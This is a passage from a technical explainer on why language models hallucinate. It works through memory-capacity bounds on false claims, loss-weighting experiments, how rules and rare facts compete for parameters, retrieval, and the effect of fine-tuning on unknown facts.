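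The theorem also treats all false claims alike, although users are much more likely to ask about some than others. *Approximate Membership Query Filters with a False Positive Free Set* (2021) considers filters with a list of non-members that they must always reject. Its lower bound suggests that such a list can require little extra memory. If the 10-bit filter for serial numbers also had to reject one million particular false strings, the minimum would rise by only about 0.14 bits per fact. For 100 million false strings, the minimum would be about 14.7 bits per fact, and for all of them it would return to 31.3. If developers can identify the falsehoods that matter most, a model could in principle reject those without storing every fact exactly.

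### Truth that follows rules

Unlike random serial numbers, most real identifiers have some structure. A 13-digit ISBN begins with 978 or 979, and its last digit is computed from the other twelve. If the 10,000 strings were ISBNs, a model that had learned these rules could reject all but 2 billion of the 10¹³ strings without memorizing any ISBN. Exact storage would take about 19.1 bits per ISBN instead of 31.3. With 10 bits per ISBN, the model would accept about 2 million false strings instead of nearly 10 billion. But it would still accept 1 in 1,024 of the false strings that satisfy the rules, which are the ones most likely to fool a reader.

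One stored fact can also answer many questions if known rules connect them. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) analyses a case in which each base fact determines the answers to several other questions in this way. The memory required then depends on the number of base facts, however many questions they answer.

When rules fully determine what is true, a small memory may be enough to avoid false claims. In *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) study learners with limited memory that see valid strings from an unknown language. The learner must eventually settle on a set of strings that contains no invalid ones and omits only a limited number of valid ones. A machine with a fixed number of internal states defines the language, so a short description can cover infinitely many valid strings, whereas a random set of serial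 numbers has no such description.

Rules also make the closed-world assumption more of a problem, though it hardly matters for arbitrary facts. If a million more serial numbers were valid but missing from the training text, the 10-bit filter would accept about 1,000 of them by chance, along with nearly 10 billion false strings. But suppose a model has learned that Alice's father is Bob and that Bob's mother is Carol. It can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother even if that claim is not in the training text, and a tester that rejected every unseen claim would reject this correct inference. Xu and colleagues therefore extend the theory to allow for true claims that are absent from the training text.

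### When only a few answers are possible

The limit is also much weaker when each question has few possible answers. Storing a birthday exactly, as one of 365 dates, takes only log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. With that much memory, the true minimum false-positive rate is zero, but the formula for sparse facts gives 1 in 365, or about one false date per person. Xu and colleagues correct for this in a version of the bound for full recall. If a share ρ of all claims is true, the minimum false-positive rate is (2^(−R) − ρ)/(1 − ρ), or zero if this is negative. For birthdays, ρ is 1/365, and the minimum reaches zero at 8.5 bits.

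In Guo and Li's experiment with small transformers, the predicted pattern of scores was visible even when facts made up 30% of all claims, although the networks then used memory less efficiently.

When a model has fewer than 8.5 bits per birthday, the best way to use its memory depends on what counts as an error. Suppose it has 5 bits for each person. It could divide the year into 32 blocks of 11 or 12 days and store each person's block. It would then accept every true birthday, along with about ten false dates per person. This is the most efficient way to accept every true claim, but it works poorly for answering questions, because a date picked from the right block is correct only about 9% of the time.

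Wang and colleagues work out the best possible accuracy for a model that always answers. If a question has K equally likely answers and the model gets a share D of the answers wrong, it needs at least

log₂ K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1)

bits per fact. For birthdays and a budget of 5 bits, the lowest possible D is about 31%. A model that may abstain could instead store 59% of the birthdays exactly and decline to answer about the other people.

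| Use of 5 bits per birthday | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a block of 11 or 12 days for everyone | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Always answer, with the highest possible accuracy | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Store some birthdays exactly and abstain on the rest | 59% | 0% | 41% |

Always answering gives about ten more correct answers per hundred questions than abstaining, but 31 more wrong ones, so abstaining is better whenever the error penalty L is above about a third. Under some scoring rules but not others, confident false claims lower the score less than any other error, even with the same memory limit.

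Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on random facts with ten possible answers each, updating only a small set of added parameters. As they added facts, the model's error rate on the training facts rose towards 90%, the rate for pure guessing. Training more parameters delayed the rise. This supports the idea that a model can lose facts it has seen, although the number of trainable parameters is only a rough proxy for memory in bits.

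The last row of the table assumes that the model can distinguish people whose birthdays it has stored from everyone else without using extra memory. That is possible if a simple rule determines whose birthdays are stored, such as everyone whose name comes before a certain point in the alphabet. But real training text covers an irregular set of people, so the model also needs memory to record who is in that set. If the text includes a random half of the people users ask about, this record takes 2 more bits per stored birthday. If it includes one person in a thousand, the record takes about 11.4 bits per stored birthday, which is more than the birthday itself takes.

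## What happens when the loss weights recall above rejection

In theory, the relative weight of facts and non-facts in the loss affects how confident a model is, while its memory budget determines how many false claims it confuses with facts. But when Guo and Li trained networks with different loss weights, they found that the weights affected more than confidence. Networks trained with more weight on recall ended up with less information about which claims were true.

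### Random strings in small transformers

The facts in the main experiment were 15,145 strings of 15 letters, drawn at random from the 26¹⁵ possible strings. All other strings were non-facts. Each network assigned a confidence score to each string it was given. The networks were two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, which is 0.58 to 2.18 parameters per fact.

Storing the set exactly would take about 58 bits per string. Guo and Li estimate that their networks held close to 2 bits per parameter, in line with earlier measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li. At that rate, even the largest network had room for only about 4.4 bits per fact, so every network had to make errors.

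At each training step, the network saw all the facts and 15,145 new random non-facts. The loss was a weighted average of the log-losses on the two groups:

loss = w/(w + 1) × (average loss on facts) + 1/(w + 1) × (average loss on non-facts)

The researchers trained networks with a fact weight w of 0.25, 1, 4 or 8. With w = 4, the average loss on facts counted four times as much as the average loss on non-facts. They trained for 30,000 steps, by which time the losses had levelled off. They then tested each network on all the facts and 200,000 non-facts, and sorted the scores for each group into a 50-bin histogram. The KL divergence between the two histograms estimates how many bits per fact the scores contain.

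### From two losses to a memory estimate

The theorem about optimal scores gives a benchmark for each run. Suppose a network has an average log-loss of 0.1 on facts and 0.05 on non-facts. The facts' score, x*, is then exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. The share of non-facts with the same score, q*, is 0.05/(−ln(1 − 0.905)), or about 2.1%. The minimum memory is log₂(1/q*), or about 5.6 bits per fact.

Of 200,000 non-facts tested, about 4,300 would then score as high as the facts. If the histograms gave a divergence of 6.5 bits instead of 5.6, the overhead would be 17%, meaning the network's scores contained 17% more information than its losses required.

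The overhead in the experiment was about 12%, so the networks came fairly close to the optimum. Most non-facts scored near 0, but some had high scores that overlapped with the facts' scores. These high-scoring non-facts were clearest when the facts' scores were close together. At low fact weights, the scores of both groups spread out. Guo and Li attribute this to the network's limited flexibility and to the sigmoid, the function that converts the network's raw output into a score. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so a change in raw output that moves a score from 0.5 to 0.73 would move a score of 0.97 only to 0.99.

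### Less stored information at higher fact weights

As the fact weight increased, the loss on facts fell and the loss on non-facts rose. Beyond a certain point, small improvements on facts came with large increases in the loss on non-facts. Information per fact also fell in networks of all three sizes.

Guo and Li give exact figures for fact weights of 1 and 4 from runs in which they also varied how common facts were:

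| Facts as a share of all claims | Bits per fact, weight 1 | Bits per fact, weight 4 | Overhead, weight 1 | Overhead, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.81 | 1.58 | 12% | 20% |
| 3% | 1.95 | 1.66 | 12% | 17% |
| 30% | 3.86 | 2.95 | 40% | 45% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 reduced the information by 13% to 24%. The networks also used the remaining information less efficiently, since the overhead rose in every row.

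The paper gives 0.3% as the share of facts in the main experiment too, which can't be right for 15,145 strings out of 26¹⁵. This hardly affects the comparison, because at about 1.6 bits per fact, the theoretical minimum for a share of 0.3% differs from the minimum for extremely rare facts by less than a hundredth of a bit.

### Moving along the frontier versus losing memory

A higher loss on non-facts does not by itself mean that a network has stored less. With a fixed memory budget, q* stays the same and the fact weight affects only the shared score, whose best value is w/(w + q*). With 2 bits per fact, q* is 25%, and the theory gives these results:

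| Fact weight | Shared score | Loss on facts | Loss on non-facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The loss on non-facts rises fivefold, and the last step barely reduces the loss on facts, yet the model has the same information in every row. It moves along a trade-off frontier, becoming more confident about both the facts and the same 25% of non-facts. If a developer accepted claims with scores above 0.9, raising the weight from 1 to 4 would increase the false-positive rate from 0 to 25%, but it would also increase recall from 0 to 100%.

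Losing memory, by contrast, increases q* itself. In the runs where 0.3% of claims were facts, the losses imply that q* rose from about 33% at weight 1 to about 40% at weight 4. If each network's shared score was the best one for its weight, the loss on non-facts would have risen from 0.46 to 0.96. About three quarters of that increase would come from moving along the frontier, and the rest from lost memory.

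Guo and Li conclude that training should emphasize rejecting non-facts more. Moving along the frontier doesn't support this advice, because it only exchanges one kind of error for another. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a fact or accept a falsehood, which the experiments can't determine. In the table, going from weight 8 to weight 0.25 lowers the model's confidence in false claims and facts equally, and the model gets no better at telling them apart.

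Lost memory is a reason to follow the advice, even for a developer who cares mainly about recall. The developer could train at weight 1 instead of weight 4, then multiply the odds of every score by four. For example, a score of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1) would become 0.92 (odds of 12 to 1). In the idealised version of the runs above, this would give a loss of about 0.08 on facts and 0.85 on non-facts. Training at weight 4 would give higher losses on both, at 0.10 and 0.96.

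The argument therefore depends on whether weighting recall reduces memory, which the theory doesn't predict. A network that held 1.81 bits per fact at weight 1 had the capacity to hold as much at weight 4. Xu and colleagues, whose bounds extend this theory, say that those bounds do not determine how training allocates capacity. The cause must lie in the training process, but the experiments don't identify it.

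Some of the missing information may also have still been in the parameters but no longer visible in the scores. High fact weights push the facts' scores towards 1, where a histogram with 50 equal bins puts 0.985 and 0.995 in the same bin. The losses don't depend on the bins, but they give only a lower bound on the information a network had, so they can't rule this out.

Stored information cannot keep rising indefinitely as the fact weight decreases. With a weight of zero, a network could minimise its loss by rejecting everything, without storing any facts. Stored information must therefore peak at some positive weight and fall if the weight is reduced further. If it was still rising at 0.25, the lowest weight in the experiment, the peak is somewhere below 0.25.

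Guo and Li used a single random seed for every experiment, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary between runs. The decline appeared at all three network sizes and all three shares of facts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the largest network had only 33,085 parameters and was trained only to memorise strings. A chatbot's parameters must also encode grammar, reasoning and everything else it has learned, and changing the weight on facts could affect how its memory is divided among them.

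### ISBNs in a pretrained model

A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about two billion parameters. The researchers adapted it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Their width, called the rank, determines the number of trainable parameters, which was 104,448 at rank 2 and 208,896 at rank 4.

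In one task, the facts were 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, like the serial numbers in the earlier example. In the other, they were 10,000 real ISBNs from Open Library, an online book catalogue. To make a false ISBN, the researchers kept the first four digits of a real one, randomised the next eight, and recalculated the final check digit so that it was valid.

Twelve runs used fact weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for the random numbers at rank 4 and for the ISBNs at both ranks. The facts again clustered around one high score, as did a substantial share of the non-facts. The overhead ranged from 14% to 22% and averaged about 18%. Guo and Li attribute the looser fit to the limitations of LoRA, which mostly makes local adjustments to what the model already does.

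The overhead was similar for ISBNs and random numbers, which the researchers take as a sign that pretraining had no measurable effect on the final frontier, though it did appear to help the model reach low losses quickly. But overhead is a poor test of whether prior knowledge helped. Useful prior knowledge about ISBNs would have lowered the model's losses and raised both the measured information and the theoretical minimum, so the ratio between them could have stayed the same.

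Bits per fact are a better comparison, and they support the same conclusion. One ISBN run, at rank 4 and weight 1, reached 3.44 bits per fact, while the average for all rank-4 runs was roughly 3.5. This similarity is a little surprising. Real ISBNs contain publisher codes, and randomising eight digits scrambles them, so a model that recognised common codes could have rejected many of the false ISBNs.

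With 3.44 bits and the average overhead, about 13% of false ISBNs would score the same as the real ones. Each trainable parameter held about 0.17 bits at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2, compared with nearly 2 in the small transformers. Doubling the rank increased the information per fact by only about a quarter. A fine-tuned model's memory for a new set of facts can therefore be far smaller than its parameter count suggests.

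### Where the non-facts come from

In all these experiments, the researchers could generate unlimited non-facts because they had decided in advance which claims were true. A random 15-letter string has less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of being one of the facts, so it doesn't need to be checked. An ISBN counts as "false" if it is not on the list of 10,000, so some of the false ones may belong to real books.

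Developers who want to train a chatbot to reject false claims first have to know which claims are false. This is easy for some questions: if Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1, the other 364 dates are wrong. Xu and colleagues create false claims for their own tests in a similar way, by pairing the beginning of a true statement with the wrong ending. But developers can't use this method for people whose birthdays they don't know, and it works less well for claims that can have several correct endings.

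### Penalising confidence in risky claims

One alternative is to estimate which claims are doubtful. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) do this during supervised fine-tuning. They train on real users' questions with answers written by DeepSeek-V3. They extract the individual factual claims from each answer and give each sentence a risk score, from 0 for well supported to 1 for unsupported. A sentence that directly relies on a riskier one gets the higher score.

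Ordinary fine-tuning would increase the probability of every token in these answers. PRISM leaves risky factual passages out of the ordinary loss and adds a penalty that lowers the model's confidence in some of their tokens. For a token with probability p, the penalty is −ln(1 − p) multiplied by the risk. At a risk of 0.5, the penalty is 0.80 when p is 0.8 and 0.35 when p is 0.5. A higher fact weight would instead reward confidence in the training claims.

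The penalty applies only if the token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was reduced in proportion to its risk. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.8 and its closest rival has 0.1. At a risk of 0.5, the reduction would lower the token to 0.4 and raise the rival to 0.3, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.7, the token would fall to 0.24 and the rival would rise to 0.38, so it does not. A token with a risk of 1 never receives the penalty, so for the most doubtful claims the method relies entirely on leaving them out of the ordinary loss.

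The researchers tested several penalty weights on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The factual average combines three tests, and the general average combines tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Penalty weight | Factual average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.01 | 75.35 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 |
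| 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 |

Xu, Zheng and Song take this to mean that a stronger penalty tends to improve factuality at the expense of general ability. The evidence for improved factuality is thin, since the factual average stays within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning and shows no clear trend.

General ability falls at the two highest weights, mostly because of lower scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The average of the other three general tests stays between 80.2 and 81.6 throughout. IFEval scores are also erratic, dropping from 60.8 to 53.4 at a weight of 0.01 and then rising to 63.4 at 0.1. The score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, falls from 76.2 to 73.1 at the highest weight, which may indicate lost knowledge.

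The method did better on two larger models. It raised the factual average from 73.0 to 75.7 on Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 on Llama 3.1-8B, and neither model's general average fell. Two of the three factual tests give the model retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether its response agrees with a reference text. These tests mainly measure how well a model uses the evidence it is given, so they can't show whether the penalty made the model forget facts or decline more questions.

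## How rules, common facts and rare facts share a model's memory

If each parameter holds 2 bits, a model with two billion parameters can hold 4 billion bits, enough for the exact birthdays of 470 million people. But training divides that space very unequally among everything the model learns, and rare facts usually get space last, so the memory available for each one can be only a few bits.

### How much a parameter can hold

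The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on synthetic biographies. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) got a higher figure by training small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits, which no rule can compress.

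They then compared those 704 bits with the trained network's log-loss on the sequence, also measured in bits. A network that has learned nothing has a loss of 704 bits. If training reduces the loss to 204, the network has memorised 500 bits of that sequence. As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Across networks of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

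The two estimates differ partly because of the data. Random sequences contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves, whereas a model trained on biographies also has to learn the sentences that express the facts. The methods differ too, since Allen-Zhu and Li relied on quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely). Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use a network.

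Guo and Li's LoRA runs gave lower values, 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, partly because LoRA makes only local adjustments to a frozen network. The figures also measure the memory used for one set of facts, which can be less than the total capacity.

Even a model's full capacity is tiny compared with its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth the size of the text. Much of the text is repetitive or follows rules, so the model doesn't need to store all of it, but it still has to be very selective.

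### Dividing the budget

Guo and Li suppose that the training text reflects a set of rules, such as grammar and logic, and an independent set of arbitrary facts. They derive a simple limit:

memory for arbitrary facts ≤ total memory − memory spent on rules

Memory here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the model's parameters reduces uncertainty about something. The information the parameters give about the rules and facts together equals the information they give about the rules, plus the information they give about the facts once the rules are known. Because the rules and facts are independent, knowing the rules can't make the parameters less informative about the facts, so the parameters alone give at most that second amount of information about the facts.

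Measuring a model's memory of a rule and of a fact separately can miss some of what it stores about the two together. Suppose separate coin flips decide the rule and the fact, and the model stores only whether the two match. It then has one bit of memory about the pair, but no information about either one alone.

Suppose a model has 2 billion bits of memory and its training text contains 100 million arbitrary facts. If rules take up 75% of the memory, 5 bits remain for each fact. By the frontier formula, a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least 1 in 32 false claims. If rules take up 90%, only 2 bits remain for each fact, and the minimum rises to 1 in 4.

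The total may also be well below the network's capacity. Developers use techniques such as stopping training early or pushing parameters towards zero to keep a model from fitting quirks of its training data. Several theories of learning link good performance on new data to storing little about the particular training examples. Guo and Li infer that training should discard information whenever this barely raises the loss, and rare arbitrary facts are obvious candidates. They argue this from theory and didn't measure the effect. They also cite work showing that a model sometimes has to memorise examples to perform well on new data.

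### Why rules and common facts come first

Log-loss favours storing whatever saves the most loss per bit of memory. Suppose a grammatical rule takes 1,000 bits to store and saves a hundredth of a bit of loss in each of a billion sentences. That is 10 million bits in total, or 10,000 for each bit of memory. A birthday takes 8.5 bits to store and saves 8.5 bits of loss each time the text mentions it, so a birthday mentioned ten times saves only 10 bits for each bit of memory.

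Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, apply this reasoning to individual facts. They ask how a model with limited memory should divide it to minimise its average loss. Each fact's loss counts in proportion to how often the fact appears, and it falls exponentially as the fact gets more memory. If each bit halves a fact's loss, the best division among four facts looks like this:

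| Mentions in the training text | Bits from a budget of 6 | Bits from a budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 6 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 6 bits, the model stores nothing about the two rarest facts, because a bit allocated to either would save less than the last bit allocated to each of the others. Doubling the memory to 12 bits lets the model store the fact mentioned four times, but not the one mentioned once. Each model therefore stores nothing about facts below a threshold frequency, and this threshold falls as the model gets larger.

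Extra training text also helps with rules sooner than with facts. Pan and colleagues prove upper bounds on the avoidable loss from syntax and from facts. The syntax bound shrinks in proportion to the amount of text, while the fact bound shrinks more slowly because longer texts keep introducing new facts. At one plausible setting, a hundred times as much text divides the syntax bound by about 100 and the fact bound by about 10. In their experiments, the loss on common and rare facts fell together at first, which they attribute to the model learning sentence patterns. After that, the loss on common facts fell before the loss on rare ones.

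Networks don't always learn rules first, though. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real web text, the loss on unseen text began to improve only once the training set exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a network without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns. A network can memorise all of a small enough training set, but a chatbot can't memorise the trillions of tokens it is trained on.

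### Below the threshold

Pan and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic profiles of people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. The models had between 3.4 million and 253 million parameters. Guo and Li report that there were 400,000 profiles and that the largest model reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of these people wrong. When the models lacked the facts, they wrote grammatical profiles with invented details instead of abstaining.

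Guo and Li attribute this to limited memory, which explains the small model's results better than the large model's. At 2 bits per parameter, the small model could hold about 36 bits per profile, and it also had to learn the sentences. The large model could hold over 1,200 bits per profile, far more than it needed for a few attributes such as a person's major and their employer's city. Its errors on rare people probably came more from how little training it got on each of them.

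The small models' guesses followed the overall statistics. About 7% of the people worked in New York, and models that had learned almost nothing else got the employer's city right about 7% of the time, apparently by defaulting to New York. Attributes with few possible values, such as the major, were easier to learn, as expected if they take fewer bits to store.

How often each person appeared mattered, as well as the number of facts. When everyone appeared equally often, models below a certain size learned very little about anyone, and accuracy rose sharply above that size. When some people appeared more often than others, accuracy rose gradually with model size, because even a small model could learn about the people who appeared most.

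Pan and colleagues also examined what happens when a model that is already full has to learn more. They filled models to different fractions of their capacity and then taught them new facts, either by supervised fine-tuning or by continuing pretraining. They mixed in 80% of the original data to limit forgetting. Every model learned all the new facts, but accuracy on the old ones depended on how full the model had been:

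| Capacity filled beforehand | Old facts correct after fine-tuning | Old facts correct after more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| 100% | 89.9% | 94.5% |
| 120% | 78.5% | 85.1% |

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning caused more forgetting because the model also had to learn a new format, which takes memory. The last row probably overstates the forgetting, since a model trained on more facts than it can hold is unlikely to have known them all beforehand. Still, the half-empty models kept nearly all their old facts, which is good evidence that old and new facts compete for space.

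### Remembering what was in the training text

Xu and colleagues add a third use of memory. Besides rules and arbitrary facts, which they call atomic facts, a model may remember which true statements it happened to see in training. They call this excess memorisation. For example, once a model can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother, remembering that this sentence was in the training text adds nothing to what it knows about the family.

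They prove that these three amounts add up exactly to the information a model holds about its training set. They then use this to extend the limit on false positives. If a model has a total of C bits and accepts all n arbitrary facts, and these are a tiny fraction of the possible claims, then

false-positive rate ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n)

C_rule is the minimum memory needed to identify the rules with a given reliability. C_gen is a lower bound on excess memorisation, calculated from the difference in the model's average loss between true statements it has seen and those it hasn't.

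Suppose a model has 100,000 bits for 10,000 arbitrary facts. With no rules to learn, it has 10 bits per fact, and the minimum false-positive rate is 1 in 1,024. If the rules take 40,000 bits, 6 bits per fact remain and the minimum rises to 1 in 64. Excess memorisation adds little to this bound. If the model has seen 10,000 of 20,000 true statements, and its average loss on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.2 higher on the unseen statements than on the seen ones, C_gen is only about 290 bits. Excess memorisation could take up much more memory than this, because the formula gives only a minimum.

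Learning a rule can leave more or less room for arbitrary facts, depending partly on how many of the rule's consequences the model would otherwise have stored.

### Experiments with rules and facts

To see how these effects combine, Xu and colleagues trained small transformers (0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters) on an artificial knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by relations. Each fact had three tokens, like "Alice, father, Bob". Some facts were arbitrary, and others could be derived from pairs of arbitrary facts. The training data included all the arbitrary facts (24,704 in the main experiments) and some of the derived ones.

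A claim's score was the probability that the network assigned to its last token. The researchers set the threshold at the lowest score of any true claim, so the network accepted every arbitrary and derived fact. They then counted how many false versions of the arbitrary facts, such as "Alice, father, Carol", also passed. With 32,768 entities to choose from, there were about 809 million false versions in total.

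One experiment varied the share of derived facts in the training set from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized networks generally accepted the fewest false claims at intermediate shares, while the larger networks were less sensitive to the share. Part of the reason may be that a small network that has seen few derived facts gives low scores to those it hasn't seen, so a threshold low enough to accept them also accepts many false claims. At high shares, arbitrary facts become a small part of training. Raising the share from 25% to 95% increased the number of derived facts from about 8,200 to about 470,000, while the number of arbitrary facts stayed the same.

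In another experiment, derived facts made up half of the training set and the number of rules was 16, 256 or 6,400. With more rules, networks of the same size accepted more false claims. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra memory that the rules require. But the number of derived facts stayed the same, so the average number of training examples per rule fell from about 1,500 with 16 rules to fewer than four with 6,400, which also made the rules harder to learn.

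A rough count suggests that limited capacity isn't the whole explanation. Identifying one of 32,768 entities takes 15 bits, so storing the last token of every arbitrary fact takes at most 371,000 bits. The 6,400 rules add at most 13 bits each, or 83,000 in total. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest network could hold all of this, although it also had to learn to predict the other tokens. Larger networks made fewer errors on the same data, which could be because they had more memory or because they were easier to train.

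### Changing the mixture

Developers can influence how a model uses its memory by choosing its training text. Xu and colleagues review earlier research in which mixing arbitrary facts with more complex text led to sudden changes in how much a model learned. This probably happens because facts that appear equally often all become worth storing at the same point.

Suppose the last bit of memory that a model uses for web text reduces its loss by 8 bits, while a bit used for arbitrary facts would reduce it by 5. The model then minimizes its loss by storing none of the facts. If the developer doubles the facts' share of the training mixture, a bit used for them reduces the loss by about 10, and the model stores them in place of the least useful patterns from the web text. A larger model might store the facts without any change to the mixture, because it has already stored the most useful patterns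 from the web text and its last bit reduces the loss by less. A mixture that works well for a large model can therefore work badly for a small one.

Xu and colleagues also analyse a deliberately crude model in which arbitrary and derived facts are numbers in two overlapping clusters. The model fits a single bell curve to both and accepts anything close enough to its centre. Adding derived facts moves the centre towards their cluster, so the model accepts more of them and fewer arbitrary ones. The false-positive rate depends only on the width of the accepted range. Whatever the mix of the two kinds of fact, the model can keep high recall for both only by widening that range and accepting more false claims. A real network can represent the two kinds separately, so the result illustrates the conflict but can't be used to estimate its size.

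Another option is to remove facts from the training text. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the facts in that text contain more information than a model can hold, the model's accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is larger when some facts appear more often than others. Morris and colleagues tested an extreme case of overloading with random sequences. One network memorised about 3.6 million bits from moderately sized datasets but only 2.0 million from the largest, a gap they expected longer training to close.

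Ye and colleagues use the training loss to select data, aiming to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. On a Wikipedia corpus, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full corpus. Under standard training, then, having about twelve times as many parameters increased the number of memorised facts by only about 30%, which means the smaller model had been using its memory badly.

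Evening out the frequencies makes more sense if the developer also removes enough facts for the rest to fit. Pan and colleagues' small models did worst when everyone appeared equally often, but those models still had to learn about everyone, so they spread their memory too thinly.

Pruning improves recall, but it doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. If a user asks about a fact that the developer removed from the training text, a calibrated model will guess unless later training has taught it to abstain. Pruning could even make abstention harder to learn if the removed facts resemble the ones that remain. But a developer who prunes the text knows exactly which facts the model hasn't seen, and could use them as examples of when to say "I don't know".

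### Memory outside the parameters

A model doesn't have to keep every fact in its parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The documents supply the arbitrary facts, and the model needs the general skills of searching and reading.

The memory limit assumes that the model stores the facts itself, and retrieval removes the need to do so. A program that looks up the 10,000 serial numbers in a file makes no mistakes, however few bits the model has for them. Guo and Li, and Xu and colleagues, both give this as a reason why retrieval should reduce hallucination, though neither paper tests it.

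In practice, the limit applies only to the combined contents of the model and the documents, and search can fail in other ways. The documents may not include the fact, the search may miss it, or the passage it finds may be false or about a different person with the same name. The model may also misread a correct passage or answer from its own memory instead. When a search finds nothing, the model still has to abstain, and developers have tried to train search agents to do this with reinforcement learning.

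Search can therefore increase the number of false statements while making a model much more useful. Suppose that, without search, a cautious model answers 30 out of 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and abstains on 65. With search, it finds a correct passage for 75 questions, a misleading one for 15 and nothing for 10. If it answers from whatever it finds and abstains otherwise, it gives 75 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. The share of its answers that are wrong rises slightly, from 14% to 17%. Search still improves its penalised score as long as the error penalty L is below 4.5. A model that always guessed, and got 70 questions wrong without search, would make far fewer errors with it.

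## What fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does to a model's answers

People who write answers for supervised fine-tuning often know facts that the model hasn't learned. Suppose one training example asks for Mia Holdner's birthday and gives April 1, but the pretraining text never mentioned her. The model can reduce its loss by storing the date or by learning to give a plausible date whenever someone asks about an unfamiliar person. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, warned in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning could teach models to hallucinate in this way. Later experiments confirmed that new facts in the fine-tuning data lead to more false answers. But many of those answers concern facts that the model could recall before fine-tuning, which a habit of guessing doesn't fully explain.

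### Sorting facts by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model that had not been fine-tuned, and about 82,000 questions based on Wikidata, an open database of facts. To find out which answers the model knew, they asked each question in ten prompts, each with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

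| Category | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always correct | any | 24% |
| Maybe known | sometimes correct | any | 25% |
| Weakly known | never correct | sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | never correct | never correct | 34% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other people and places. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and its test accuracy had dropped. The drop was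 larger when more of the facts were unknown.

A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known facts learned − 8.3 × unknown facts learned

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned both. The measured accuracy for this mixture was somewhat higher but fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

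These models never abstained, so they gave a false answer for every fact they lost. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, by a little over a third as much, on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

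Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts. Training on maybe-known facts gave higher overall accuracy than training only on the best-known facts (43.6% against 40.5%), mainly because accuracy on other maybe-known facts was 70% rather than 60%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model on short answers. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), other controlled studies have since found the same kind of harm in long-form text and general instruction data.

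### Learning how to guess

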